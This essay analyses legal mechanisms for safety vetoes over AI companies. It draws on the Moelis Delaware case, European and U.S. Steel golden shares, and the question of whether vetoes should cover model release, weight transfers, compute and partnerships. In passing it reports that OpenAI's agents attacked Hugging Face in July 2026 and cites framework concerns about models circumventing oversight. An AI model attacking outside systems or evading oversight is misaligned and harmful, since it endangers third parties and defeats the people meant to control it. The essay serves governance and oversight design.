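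### The Moelis case and the breadth of a veto

If narrow vetoes are easy to avoid, an investor can seek a broad one. Ken Moelis did this when he took his investment bank, Moelis & Company, public in 2014. According to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026), he held 96.8% of the voting power. He also signed an agreement with the company that required the board to get his approval for a long list of decisions, including most major ones. A pension fund for firefighters in West Palm Beach, Florida, bought shares in November 2014 and sued over the agreement in March 2023.

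The Court of Chancery ruled for the fund in February 2024. The company had used a private contract to give away much of its directors' freedom to decide for themselves. Section 141(a) permits this only through the statute or the charter, so the court treated the approval rights as void, as Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Controversial Moelis Decision* explains.

The outcome might have been different if the company had put the same terms in its charter. The founder had almost all the votes, so he could presumably have had the charter amended. But a charter is a public document that anyone can read before buying shares, and amending it normally takes a stockholder vote. A contract can be much easier to overlook and, if the company and the founder both agree, to change.

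Many companies had agreements with their founders or large investors that now looked doubtful. Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18), which took effect in August 2024. It allows such contracts with stockholders even if the charter doesn't provide for them. The board decides the minimum the stockholder must give in return. The contract still can't do anything Delaware law would forbid a charter to do. *Stockholders Agreements* (2026), a DealLawyers.com blog post, calls the legislature's changes "significant & controversial".

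Section 122(18) suits OpenAI's arrangement fairly well because the nonprofit that holds the contract also owns shares. An independent safety institute without shares could not make such a contract itself, but a stockholder could make one that required the company to get the institute's consent.

The new section could cause a problem for safety vetoes, however, because it refers to actions "specified in the contract". An investor could argue that "actions relating to safety and security" doesn't specify anything. The nonprofit could reply that the phrase identifies a type of action and that the legislature did not require a list. The nonprofit's argument seems stronger, since lawyers often specify things by category, but the investor's objection would be much weaker if the contract also gave examples.

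The legislature's change did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the Moelis appeal continued. On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Chancery ruling without deciding whether the agreement was valid. It relied instead on the distinction between void acts, which have no legal effect and which people can challenge at any time, and voidable acts, which stand unless somebody challenges them promptly.

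According to O'Connell and Lagoumis's *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* (2026), the supreme court's test is whether the company had any lawful way to adopt the terms. Moelis & Company could have used its charter, so the agreement was at most voidable. The fund should normally have sued within three years of its claim arising in 2014, but it waited nearly nine. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the judges also avoided ruling on the substance of the new section 122(18).

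A broad contractual veto is therefore safer from legal challenge than it was in early 2024, though nobody knows exactly how safe. If the contract for OpenAI's safety committee dates from the October 2025 restructuring, an investor who thinks it was invalid from the start probably has until about October 2028 to sue. If the committee blocks an important release before then, investors will have a reason to challenge the whole contract, whereas if it first does so in 2029, they may be able to challenge only that use of the veto.

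### A transfer of weights to an affiliate

Both sets of cases are relevant to a problem that an AI company could easily face. No court has ruled on anything like the example that follows, so the answers are inferences from the decisions above.

Suppose a nonprofit owns a quarter of an AI developer, and the developer needs approval from the nonprofit's safety committee for "actions relating to safety and security", wording close to that in OpenAI's agreement with California. The committee has asked for two more months of tests on a new model. The developer also owns 60% of a cloud company that has been in business for five years. The developer's managers license the model to the cloud company and copy the weights to that company's servers. A week later, the cloud company releases the model to its customers.

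The committee would struggle to show that the release itself needed its approval. The right covers the developer's actions, and under *Sunstates* a subsidiary's action doesn't count as its parent's just because the parent controls the subsidiary. The cloud company is plainly not a sham. If the managers had created it that month, the committee could argue that they had set it up to evade the veto, but the Fletcher case makes this argument risky.

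The committee should therefore concentrate on the transfer, which the developer did carry out itself. *Benchmark* treated the issuance of shares after the merger in this way. Copying the weights of an untested model to another company's servers is, in ordinary English, an action relating to security. If the managers knew what the cloud company planned to do, the copying also relates to safety.

The developer's lawyers would probably cite *Warner* in response. If the same document separately lists deals that need the nonprofit's consent, including sales of material assets, the lawyers could say that the drafters dealt with transfers there and chose not to include licences. The committee could reply, as in *Avatex*, that a court must give every word some effect, and that "security" means very little if it excludes sending the weights to someone else. The committee seems to have the better argument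 about the transfer, but its members could not be confident of getting an injunction.

The veto holder would be in a far worse position if the cloud company had received the weights a year earlier, under a routine agreement that nobody objected to. The developer would then have no step left that needed approval, much as with Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India.

Some of the answers also depend on whether the approval right is in a contract or in the charter.

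| Question | Contract between the developer and the nonprofit | Developer's charter |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a broad veto lawful? | Section 122(18), because the nonprofit is a stockholder | The exception in section 141(a) |
| How would a judge read it? | Probably under ordinary contract rules | Probably under the rule that special rights must be clear, especially if the veto belongs to a class of shares |
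| Who could sue to enforce it? | The nonprofit | The nonprofit as a stockholder, and perhaps other stockholders |
| Who could weaken it? | The developer and the nonprofit, by agreement | The board and stockholders, with any extra consent the charter requires |
| Could it bind the cloud company? | Yes, if the cloud company signs it | Not directly, but it could forbid the developer to let the cloud company act |

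The committee does not appear in the third row. Its members may know best why the release was dangerous, but the contract belongs to the nonprofit, so the nonprofit's full board would probably have to decide to sue. A drafter can give the committee its own right to go to court and a budget for lawyers, to spare it the trouble that Ben & Jerry's directors had.

Other stockholders may be able to enforce a charter because, as Noble put it, a charter is a contract among the stockholders as well as with the company. Few investors would want to sue to delay a profitable product, although one who feared a huge liability might. Members of the public could not enforce either document, even if they were most at risk. At OpenAI, California's attorney general could also act under the company's separate agreement with the state.

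Better wording would settle most of this. For example, the clause could bar the developer from directly or indirectly releasing a model or transferring its weights without the committee's approval, "whether by sale, licence, merger or otherwise", and from permitting any company it controls to do so. This would cover the developer's own transfer, which is easy to leave out, as the Fletcher case shows, and the subsidiary's release, which *Sunstates* would otherwise allow.

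The clause would still not cover a partner that the developer doesn't control. If the developer owned 20% of the cloud company instead of 60%, it could hardly promise to stop the release. The licence itself would need to bar the cloud company from releasing the model until the committee agreed, and the committee would have to see the licence before anyone signed it.

### Whether a charity's veto would fare better

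Judges would arguably read a safety veto more generously than an investor's. Courts read preferred stockholders' rights strictly because these stockholders are asking for better terms than others get, usually to protect their own money. A nonprofit's safety committee isn't trying to increase its share of the proceeds. Very few companies have a safety veto, so a generous reading of one would not upset hundreds of similar deals.

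OpenAI's safety committee also benefits from having its approval right in a contract rather than in the terms of a class of stock, because the rule about special share rights may not apply. A judge would then read the contract's words in their ordinary sense and, if they were ambiguous, consider what the parties were trying to achieve. OpenAI accepted the right while two attorneys general were deciding whether to oppose its restructuring, so a judge could reasonably doubt that the parties meant to let a subsidiary release a model that the committee had refused to approve.

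But the nonprofit and the attorneys general had their own lawyers, and either could have asked for a clause on affiliates. Investors in an AI company also need to know what its directors can do without permission, whether a charity or a hedge fund holds the veto. The August 2026 ruling on Ben & Jerry's is not encouraging either. The judge was not applying Delaware's rule on preferred stock, but he gave the mission's guardians only the powers listed in their agreement.

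A charity would probably do somewhat better than an investor when a document's wording is ambiguous. It would be unwise to expect more, because even a judge who sympathised with the charity's mission would need some wording in the document to rely on. OpenAI's case is further complicated because disputes over its agreement with California go to a court in San Francisco, while a Delaware court might hear a dispute over the nonprofit's contract. The two courts could interpret similar wording differently.

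## Government golden shares in Europe and at U.S. Steel

Governments hold vetoes over private companies to protect the public, which is closer to a safety committee's purpose than investors' usual aim of protecting their money. They too have had trouble putting such a broad purpose into words. They often hold these vetoes through a golden share, which carries special approval rights. On 4 June 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled on the special rights that Portugal, France and Belgium had kept over privatised companies, and upheld only Belgium's. In June 2025 the United States government took a golden share in U.S. Steel, and within about three months the White House was threatening to use it.

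### A test about investment

The court based all three judgments on the free movement of capital. The European Community's treaty banned restrictions on investment between member states, and the court reasoned that investors would be less willing to buy into a company if a minister could block them. It applied this reasoning even to rules that treated foreigners and nationals alike. *Turn of the Tide*, a commentary on the judgments, argues that the court "severely cut back" states' powers to regulate market transactions.

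A state could still defend a restriction on grounds such as public security. The restriction had to serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. If investors needed permission, they also had to be able to learn the criteria beforehand and challenge a refusal.

This test applies to AI companies only by analogy, since the treaty restrained European governments and not American companies. It was also designed to protect investors, so a veto that passed was one they could understand and contest, but not necessarily one that would keep anyone safe. Still, the managers of an AI company want to know in advance what a safety committee might refuse and why, much as investors wanted to know what a minister might refuse.

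In *Commission v Portugal* (2002), the European Court of Justice considered two Portuguese rules for certain privatised companies in banking, insurance, energy and transport. One limited how many shares investors from other member states could buy. The other required anyone who wanted to hold more than 10% to get the finance minister's permission. The government said it had promised not to use the first rule. The court replied that officials can change such a practice whenever they like, so investors would remain unsure of their rights until Portugal changed the law. Portugal defended the 10% rule by citing aims such as choosing a strategic partner and making companies more efficient, but the court held that economic aims can never justify such a restriction.

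The court's point about promises applies outside Portugal too. An announcement by OpenAI that it interprets "safety and security" generously would be welcome, but management could interpret the phrase less generously next year.

### Why France lost and Belgium won

In 1993 France gave itself a golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. A year later Belgium took golden shares in SNTC, which owned energy pipelines, and in the gas company Distrigaz. The table compares the rules as the court described them in *Commission v France* (2002) and *Commission v Belgium* (2002).

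| Feature | France | Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or opposition | Investors needed approval before their stake passed 10%, 20% or a third; the minister could also oppose certain asset transfers | The company gave notice and the minister could oppose; it needed no approval |
| Deadlines | The judgment mentions none | 21 days after notice of a transfer; shorter limits for annulling board decisions |
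| Assets named | Majority stakes in four subsidiaries, for the right to oppose transfers | Major pipelines and other strategic assets, such as gas storage |
| Stated criteria | "The national interest" | Harm to the national interest in energy, or conflict with energy policy guidelines |
| Court review | The judgment describes no procedure | Belgium's highest administrative court could suspend or annul a decision, for which the minister had to give reasons |
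| Result | Breach of the treaty | Upheld |

The court accepted that both countries had a legitimate aim, since a fuel shortage in a crisis could endanger the public. France lost because its decree gave investors "no indication whatever" of the circumstances in which the minister would refuse approval. An Italian company that wanted 12% of Elf, for example, could easily learn that it needed approval, but not what it would have to show or promise to get it.

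France's right to oppose asset transfers also failed, although it closely resembled the Belgian right. It covered four named subsidiaries and applied only after Elf had made a decision. Listing the assets was not enough, because nothing limited the minister's reasons for opposing a transfer.

Belgium's criteria weren't very precise either. The minister could oppose a transfer if he or she "considers" that it harms the national interest in the energy sector, which is only a little narrower than the French wording. The court was arguably generous in calling this an objective criterion. The Belgian rule seems to have survived mainly because of other limits on the minister's power. It covered assets that clearly mattered to energy supply, and the minister had to act quickly and give reasons that a judge could check. Even the duty to give reasons rested on Belgium's own statements to the court.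 The European Commission, which had brought the cases, did not contradict them.

France's main power was also less directly tied to the risk of a fuel shortage, because it governed who owned Elf's shares, whereas the Belgian powers covered the pipelines. The Commission argued that France could protect its fuel supply better with rules on using oil stocks in a crisis. France answered that it would need to requisition Elf's reserves abroad, which it could do only if the company's decision-making stayed in France. That was a reasonable argument for some control, but the decree also let the minister refuse an investor for reasons unrelated to oil.

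In February 1999 France had offered to require approval only where a purchase "might threaten to disrupt France's supplies of petroleum products", a criterion about as specific as Belgium's. The Commission thought the offer inadequate, and the court judged the decree as it stood. Agence Europe reported that France later did enough to comply for the Commission to close the case, while Portugal had not yet reported any changes.

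### What an AI company could borrow from Belgium

A company could have tried to use up the 21 days by sending the minister a vague, one-page notice. The Belgian decrees reduced this risk by letting the minister set rules for what a notice had to contain. A safety committee would want the same right, because otherwise management could start the review period before handing over the test results.

The decrees also covered decisions that nobody told the government about. Two government representatives sat on each company's board without a vote. They had four working days after a meeting to ask the minister to annul a decision that conflicted with energy policy. Their request suspended the decision, which became final if the minister did not annul it within eight working days. If the company had not properly invited them to the meeting, the four days began only when one of them learned of the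 decision. A similar rule could have helped the OpenAI directors who heard by chance about the GPT-4 test in India, though it would have bound OpenAI and not Microsoft.

By Belgium's own account, notifying the minister did not suspend a transfer, so a company could have gone ahead during the 21 days. That may be acceptable for a pipeline, which stays in place during a dispute over who owns it. But someone who receives a model's weights can copy them within hours, and no court order can reliably get every copy back. A safety committee would therefore need the transfer to wait until the deadline had passed.

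Twenty-one days might also be too short to review a powerful new model. If the committee needed more data, as OpenAI's committee often has, a fixed deadline would reward staff for answering slowly. The deadline could be extended by the time the committee spends waiting for answers, but there would then need to be a limit on how often it could ask.

Belgium told the Commission in 1998 that it had never used its special rights. The court therefore approved them based on their wording, with no record of whether ministers would use them promptly or companies would obey.

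### The list in U.S. Steel's charter

Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, announced in December 2023 that it would buy U.S. Steel. President Joe Biden blocked the purchase on national security grounds in January 2025. Donald Trump, who had also opposed it, ordered a new review and approved the deal that June, after the companies accepted a national security agreement. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, describes the golden share that came with this agreement as the American government's first.

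The share carries no claim on profits. It lets the government appoint one director and veto certain decisions. The full security agreement is not public, but U.S. Steel disclosed much of the list in its charter and other securities filings. According to Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025), S&P Global (2025) and The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*, the company needs consent before it can:

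- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home abroad
- reduce the investment Nippon promised, which comes to nearly $11 billion by 2028
- close, idle or sell Granite City Works, in Illinois, before 18 June 2027, or any other existing plant before 18 June 2035
- move production or jobs out of the United States
- make a material purchase of a competing American business
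- merge or consolidate with another company
- materially change where it gets its raw materials and steel, with some exceptions
- take certain decisions about trade and labour

The limits on closing or idling plants have exceptions for temporary idling and acts of God. S&P Global also reports a rule against average spot prices below 85% of a market index, which seems to concern rival steelmakers more than national security.

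The drafters avoided several of the mistakes that weakened investors' vetoes in Delaware. For example, they named mergers, so U.S. Steel could not easily avoid the consent requirement by merging into another company. The charter also makes any action taken without consent "null and void ab initio", meaning it never had legal effect. That is stronger than a claim for damages, but declaring a plant closure void does not bring back workers who have found other jobs. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a researcher at the Atlantic Council think tank, considers the government's options for enforcing the arrangement relatively weak, according to the Harvard comment.

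Unusually, the charter gives the power to a named person, although the White House told Associated Press that it belonged to whoever was president. While Trump is president, the company needs the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee". At any other time, it needs consent from the Treasury and Commerce departments. The charter also bars anyone connected with Ancora, an investment firm that had tried to replace U.S. Steel's management, from serving as Trump's designee. A company negotiating a safety veto might likewise try to exclude its critics, and an attorney general reviewing the terms should look for such a clause.

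The U.S. Steel share would probably have failed the European court's test, had the test applied. Its published terms are quite precise about which decisions need consent, but they give no criteria for refusing and no deadline. In this respect they resemble the French decree more than the Belgian ones. The Harvard comment explains that American courts cannot review a president's finding that a foreign purchase threatens national security, and have little room to challenge the conditions the government attaches. The comment nevertheless supports the share, partly because the companies consented to it and many of its terms had appeared in earlier security agreements.

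### Granite City

In early September 2025 U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City Works, where about 800 members of the steelworkers' union worked. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, contacted the chief executive, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by The Japan Times (2025). On 19 September the company said it would keep supplying slabs to the plant. It said its goal had been "to maintain flexibility" and that it was pleased to have found a solution.

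Accounts differ on whether the government used its veto. The Harvard comment treats the episode as a veto, and *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) relays the *Journal*'s report that Trump used the power to stop the shutdown. But the White House said it had intervened "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority" (quoted in Transport Topics, 2025). If so, the government never formally refused consent. Nikki Budzinski, a local member of Congress, also credited the reversal to public pressure, so the share may not have been the only reason for it.

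The listed terms probably covered the decision. The charter barred the company from idling Granite City for another 21 months, and the White House described the plan as idling. U.S. Steel could have argued that it was stopping one activity while keeping the plant open, or that the idling was temporary. The second argument would have had some force if the company could name a restart date. Neither argument was tested, because the company backed down within about two weeks.

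The list's main benefit was that speed. Lutnick could point to a plant and a date in the company's own charter, so he did not have to prove that losing slab processing in Illinois would endanger the country. Managers could also see that fighting him would be risky. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had no such clause when they opposed closing the Waterbury factory.

But the list could only prevent actions, and only for a limited time. On the day of the reversal, the United Steelworkers (2025) told its members that the promises to keep plants open were short- and mid-range commitments, and that real job security came from investing in the plants. Once the Granite City clause expired in June 2027, the company could close the plant without anyone's consent, unless another term applied.

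In December 2025 U.S. Steel began restarting one of Granite City's two blast furnaces. The company's *U. S. Steel to Restart Granite City’s Blast Furnace B* (2025) attributed this to customer demand and ordinary business planning. The published consent rights let the government block a closure but not order a restart. Political pressure may have helped, since the company had recently planned to do less at the plant, but its commercial explanation is plausible and no public evidence contradicts it.

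### Pressure beyond the list

The government settled the Granite City dispute without publishing a refusal or its reasons. This was quick and took little effort, and a safety committee may often prefer to work the same way. But a private threat leaves no record of what the holder believed the clause covered, so the clause's scope has to be argued again in the next dispute. It also lets the holder seek things it could not formally demand, because a company that needs its consent for a merger next year has good reason to cooperate now.

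In November 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025) appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the government's director and made William Kimmitt, an under secretary at Commerce, the designee for the consent rights. Having officials handle the share day to day should make the power easier to use consistently. But both men were to serve only while they were government employees, unless Trump decided otherwise, so they had little independence from him.

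By September 2026, U.S. Steel was negotiating a new contract with the United Steelworkers. *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a Bloomberg Law article reposted by Portside, reported that the security agreement was complicating these talks and those at a competitor, Cleveland-Cliffs. The list includes certain labour decisions, but the published summaries do not make clear whether a wage settlement is one of them. Even if it isn't, the government has a say over plant closures and investment cuts, two ways the company might try to pay for higher wages.

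Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations* quotes a lawyer who thought officials could certainly meddle in a collective bargaining agreement. The union said Trump had "assumed a startling degree of personal power over a corporation". There is no clear public evidence that Trump used the share to impose terms in the 2026 talks. Granite City appears to be the only reported use of the veto up to late 2026.

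Noah (2026) wrote in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections* that holding the share also put Trump in an awkward position. If steelworkers were unhappy with the result of the talks, they could reasonably ask why a president with so much influence over the company had not helped them. A safety committee could be in a similar position after an accident, because people who know it can block decisions will blame it for the ones it let through. This may make the committee more careful, but it may also make it object to things mainly to protect itself.

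### The case for flexible wording

Governments and safety committees cannot foresee every threat. U.S. Steel's published list deals well with the threats people worried about in 2025, such as a foreign owner closing plants. It does not clearly cover a case in which the company keeps a plant open but stops replacing its most skilled workers, until it can no longer make a type of steel the navy needs. That would matter more to national security than a change of the company's name, which the list does cover.

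AI companies face the same problem on a shorter timescale. Someone drafting a list in early 2026 would probably have included model releases, large training runs and transfers of weights, but might well have left out a decision to restart tests after an incident, such as the one OpenAI's staff made in July. A power over "decisions relating to safety" would at least have let the committee argue that it should have been asked.

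Flexible wording can also help the company. The Harvard comment argues that a golden share preserves "optionality" because the company can try to persuade the government that a particular action is harmless, whereas traditional security agreements set fixed limits. Similarly, a safety committee could approve a harmless transfer of weights in a day, while a flat ban would block it. The comment accepts that golden shares may only rarely be the right solution, partly because the prospect of continuing government involvement might deter buyers whose deals pose little risk.

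In the Belgian case, the European court also saw value in some flexibility. The Commission had suggested replacing the minister's veto with long-term planning or precise standards for gas companies. The court doubted that planning would allow a quick enough reaction in a crisis. It thought detailed standards could restrict companies more than a right to oppose a few specific kinds of decision, since the standards would apply every day and the minister might never object.

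The holder of a flexible power can use it for purposes other than the intended one. The government obtained its share in U.S. Steel to protect national security, but at Granite City it may have cared at least as much about jobs in Illinois. It could reasonably argue that the country needs steelmaking capacity in a war. Because the government did not have to give reasons, outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more. A safety committee could misuse its veto in the same way, for example by blocking a contract because its members disliked the customer's politics.

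Belgium's approach offers a workable compromise. A charter could let a committee oppose any transfer of a powerful model's weights that it believed would endanger the public, and the charter would not have to list every possible danger. The company would have to give full notice and wait for the committee's answer, which would be due by a deadline and include written reasons. If publishing the reasons would reveal a security flaw, the committee could give them confidentially to a judge or regulator. At Granite City, written reasons would have shown whether the government thought stopping slab processing counted as idling, and the company and union would have known what the clause meant before the next dispute.

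## Release, weights, compute and partnerships compared

Belgium kept its veto partly because it covered pipelines and gas storage, which clearly mattered to the country's energy supply. An AI company's decisions vary more. A model launch has a date and a test report, but a company rarely decides on a single day how much computing power to give its safety research. The table gives short answers to six questions about each of the four decisions.

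| Question | Release | Weights | Compute | Partnerships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How directly does it bear on serious harm? | Directly, once people can use the model | Directly, if someone copies them | Directly for a dangerous training run, loosely for budgets | It depends on what the partner does |
| Can the company reverse it? | Mostly, if the model runs on its own servers | No | It can stop a run, but not recover lost research time | Only if the contract allows it |
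| Is there a clear moment of decision? | Usually | Yes for a transfer, no for daily security | Yes for starting a run, no for dividing up chips | Yes, the signature |
| What must the holder know? | Test results and planned safeguards | Who could copy or run the model | What the run might produce and what contains it | The terms and the intended use, which may be secret |
| How can managers bypass a veto? | Call the launch an update, or use the model only internally | Send the weights early, under a routine agreement | Split a run, or relabel product work as safety | Amend the contract later, or sell through a reseller |
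| What does a wrong veto cost? | Delayed revenue and benefits | An unhappy partner | Idle chips and lost ground | A lost customer, perhaps a hostile government |

### Whether "release" starts too late

Release suits a veto well. Staff already write up their tests before a launch, so the veto holder can review the results. If the holder approves a model it should have refused, the company can still switch the model off, though it can't undo what users did in the meantime. If the holder refuses a model by mistake, the company loses some weeks of revenue, and the delay prevents whatever good the model would have done, such as helping software companies find flaws before attackers did. OpenAI's safety committee has formally asked for a delay twice, apparently without much damage to the company.

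It is harder to say when the veto should begin. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, and during development for a "Critical" one, whatever OpenAI plans to do with it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

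In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the older *Preparedness Framework*. That is a fair description of how it treats internal use, but the new document covers much smaller harms. It counts a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

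California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a third example of a company safety framework.

| Document | Use inside the company | New versions of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
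| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Covers significant agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only staff use them | Covers updates with an unexpectedly large rise in capability, and major changes in how people can use a model |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Covers it "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight | OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an update |
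| Google DeepMind's framework | Requires safeguards for "high-risk internal deployment" of models that could speed up AI research; requires safeguards against misuse only for outside users | Requires a new assessment if capabilities have risen enough to undermine the earlier safety reasoning |
| SB 53 | The company's framework must address extensive internal use and the catastrophic risks it creates | The company must publish a report on a substantially modified version |

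SB 53 requires companies to manage catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI's newer framework mentions only that internal risk, which looks like a slight narrowing of the requirement. SB 53 doesn't let any outside body block a model, but a charter could borrow its idea of extensive internal use as a trigger for the veto.

DeepMind's split makes some sense, because a terrorist can't misuse a model that only DeepMind's engineers can reach, whereas a model can sabotage research without any outside user. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company had begun requiring safety reviews for large internal rollouts in September 2025. But the current framework requires no such safeguards before "further development", so it would not stop a training run on these grounds.

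Wording of this kind has already caused a dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. For such models, the *Preparedness Framework* lists safeguards against a misaligned model before "large-scale internal deployment", and the group argued that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model could also act alone for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The framework mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the risk but not in its list of safeguards. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, a group of staff appointed by OpenAI's leadership decides.

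Astra, the first model OpenAI classed as Critical, shows how much can happen before a launch. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company stopped running advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of the latest models it meant to deploy.

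OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused the work that fell short of its stricter security rules. The company restarted its largest training run three weeks later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September. Managers had made at least four decisions in six weeks, while a committee with power over release alone would have had only one to make, at the end of that period.

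OpenAI now accepts much of this argument. On 1 September, it wrote that models pose a danger of taking unauthorised actions during internal development as well as on release. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

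But OpenAI still controls when a pause ends. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this circular because OpenAI had never published the standard. The framework also promised an update before any model reached Critical, but Not For Private Gain points out that Astra reached it before the update. In August OpenAI described its new controls and promised to revise the framework, but under the existing wording managers could write a standard and declare the next day that they had met it. A safety committee would need to approve the standard, because otherwise managers could end its halt to development whenever they wanted.

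The veto should probably start to apply when people or agents inside the company, beyond the team that trains and tests a model, begin using it for ordinary work. Requiring approval for every experiment would swamp a committee, since researchers may run hundreds a week. Training needs a higher threshold. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, described a simple version the company once had. It could deploy only models whose risk score was "medium" or lower after safeguards, but could continue developing models that scored "high".

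### Guarding weights and handing them over

A company can't reliably recover stolen weights, so securing weights matters at least as much as releasing them. Security is also much harder to veto, because a company meets or misses a security standard every day.

For models it rates High, OpenAI requires restricted access, strong authentication, outside audits and staff on call around the clock. Several people should approve changes to critical infrastructure. OpenAI's newer framework adds details such as encrypting unreleased weights, screening employees and limiting outgoing connections. A committee can reject a bad security policy, but it can't prevent lapses such as an unpatched server or a lost laptop by voting.

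Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each dangerous capability. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on frontier risk, welcomes a new, stricter level called 2+ but calls the governance section thin and notes that much depends on internal judgment. DeepMind can accept a lower level than recommended if its security matches or exceeds what other companies apply to similar models. It could therefore follow its framework with weak security if every other company's security were also weak.

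OpenAI has a related exception that lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI's managers judge whether they have met them. Anthropic likewise loosened its insider-theft standard shortly before a launch, without needing its trust's consent.

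The holder needs other powers for daily security. It could decide whether to allow any weakening of the written standard, and it could hire outsiders to attack the company's systems. Suppose it gives a team four weeks to reach the weights, and they succeed in nine days. The holder could then order repairs and stop the company from training anything more capable until a second team fails to reach them. G42's pause rule works in a similar way.

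A transfer of weights is a much better subject for a veto. People have to sign an agreement and send the files, and before that the veto holder can ask who will be able to copy them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats releasing weights as a change that may need a fresh review. A wrong refusal also does fairly little harm, because the partner can often use the model through the developer's servers instead, though this may be slower or more expensive.

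"Transfer" is hard to define for model weights because AI companies rent much of their computing power, so their weights routinely sit in other organisations' buildings. A clause covering every movement of weights would require a vote whenever engineers added a data centre. A better clause would apply when another organisation gains the means to copy the model, or to run it without the developer's monitoring. It would usually exempt rented servers, but it would cover giving Microsoft a copy of GPT-4 that it could test on users in India.

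### A veto, a fixed share or control over large training runs

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received its 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

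The promise was weak even as written. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023, making the team's share 20,000. The promise could have meant 20,000 chips for the full four years, or only the work those chips could do in one year, spread over four. And because it covered only the computing capacity OpenAI had already secured, the team's share of the total would shrink as the company grew. If capacity tripled every year, 20,000 chips would be less than 1% of the total after three years. Nobody outside the company had a right to see the accounts or enforce the promise.

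A charter could fix most of this by guaranteeing safety research a share of the company's current computing capacity and having an auditor check it every quarter. The drafters would still have to decide what counts as safety research. OpenAI estimates that its new system for monitoring models uses roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. If monitoring counted towards a 20% share, a company could meet most of the requirement without running any alignment experiments. OpenAI was right to devote compute to monitoring, but monitoring does a different job from research that might only matter in three years. A fixed share can also be the wrong size, since a team with few good ideas will waste some of its compute.

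A veto over how the company divides its compute would be worse, because the holder would need to know nearly everything management knows. It would have to compare a research project with a product launch, a new customer and a cheaper way of running old models, and repeat the comparison when prices changed the following week.

A veto over buying compute would go further. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported that Anthropic disclosed $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure in the filing for its stock market listing. (The $517 billion estimate above was for agreements worth "up to" that amount, so the two figures probably count different things.) A body that could refuse such leases would decide how large the company became. It might also do little for safety, because the same data centre can be used to train a dangerous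 model or to answer homework questions.

The leases still matter to a safety committee because they make delay expensive. If a company pays $10 billion a year for a cluster, leaving it idle for six weeks wastes about $1.2 billion, and managers will cite that loss when the committee hesitates. But blocking one training run seldom idles a whole cluster. OpenAI continued with smaller runs and tests while it held back its largest run, so most of its chips were presumably still in use.

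Among decisions about compute, starting a large training run is best suited to a veto. It has a date, engineers can estimate the run's size beforehand, and the veto holder can ask specific questions about how the company will contain the model. If a veto turns out to be a mistake, the company starts the run some weeks late. The safety documentation OpenAI has proposed would also give a committee something to read before it voted.

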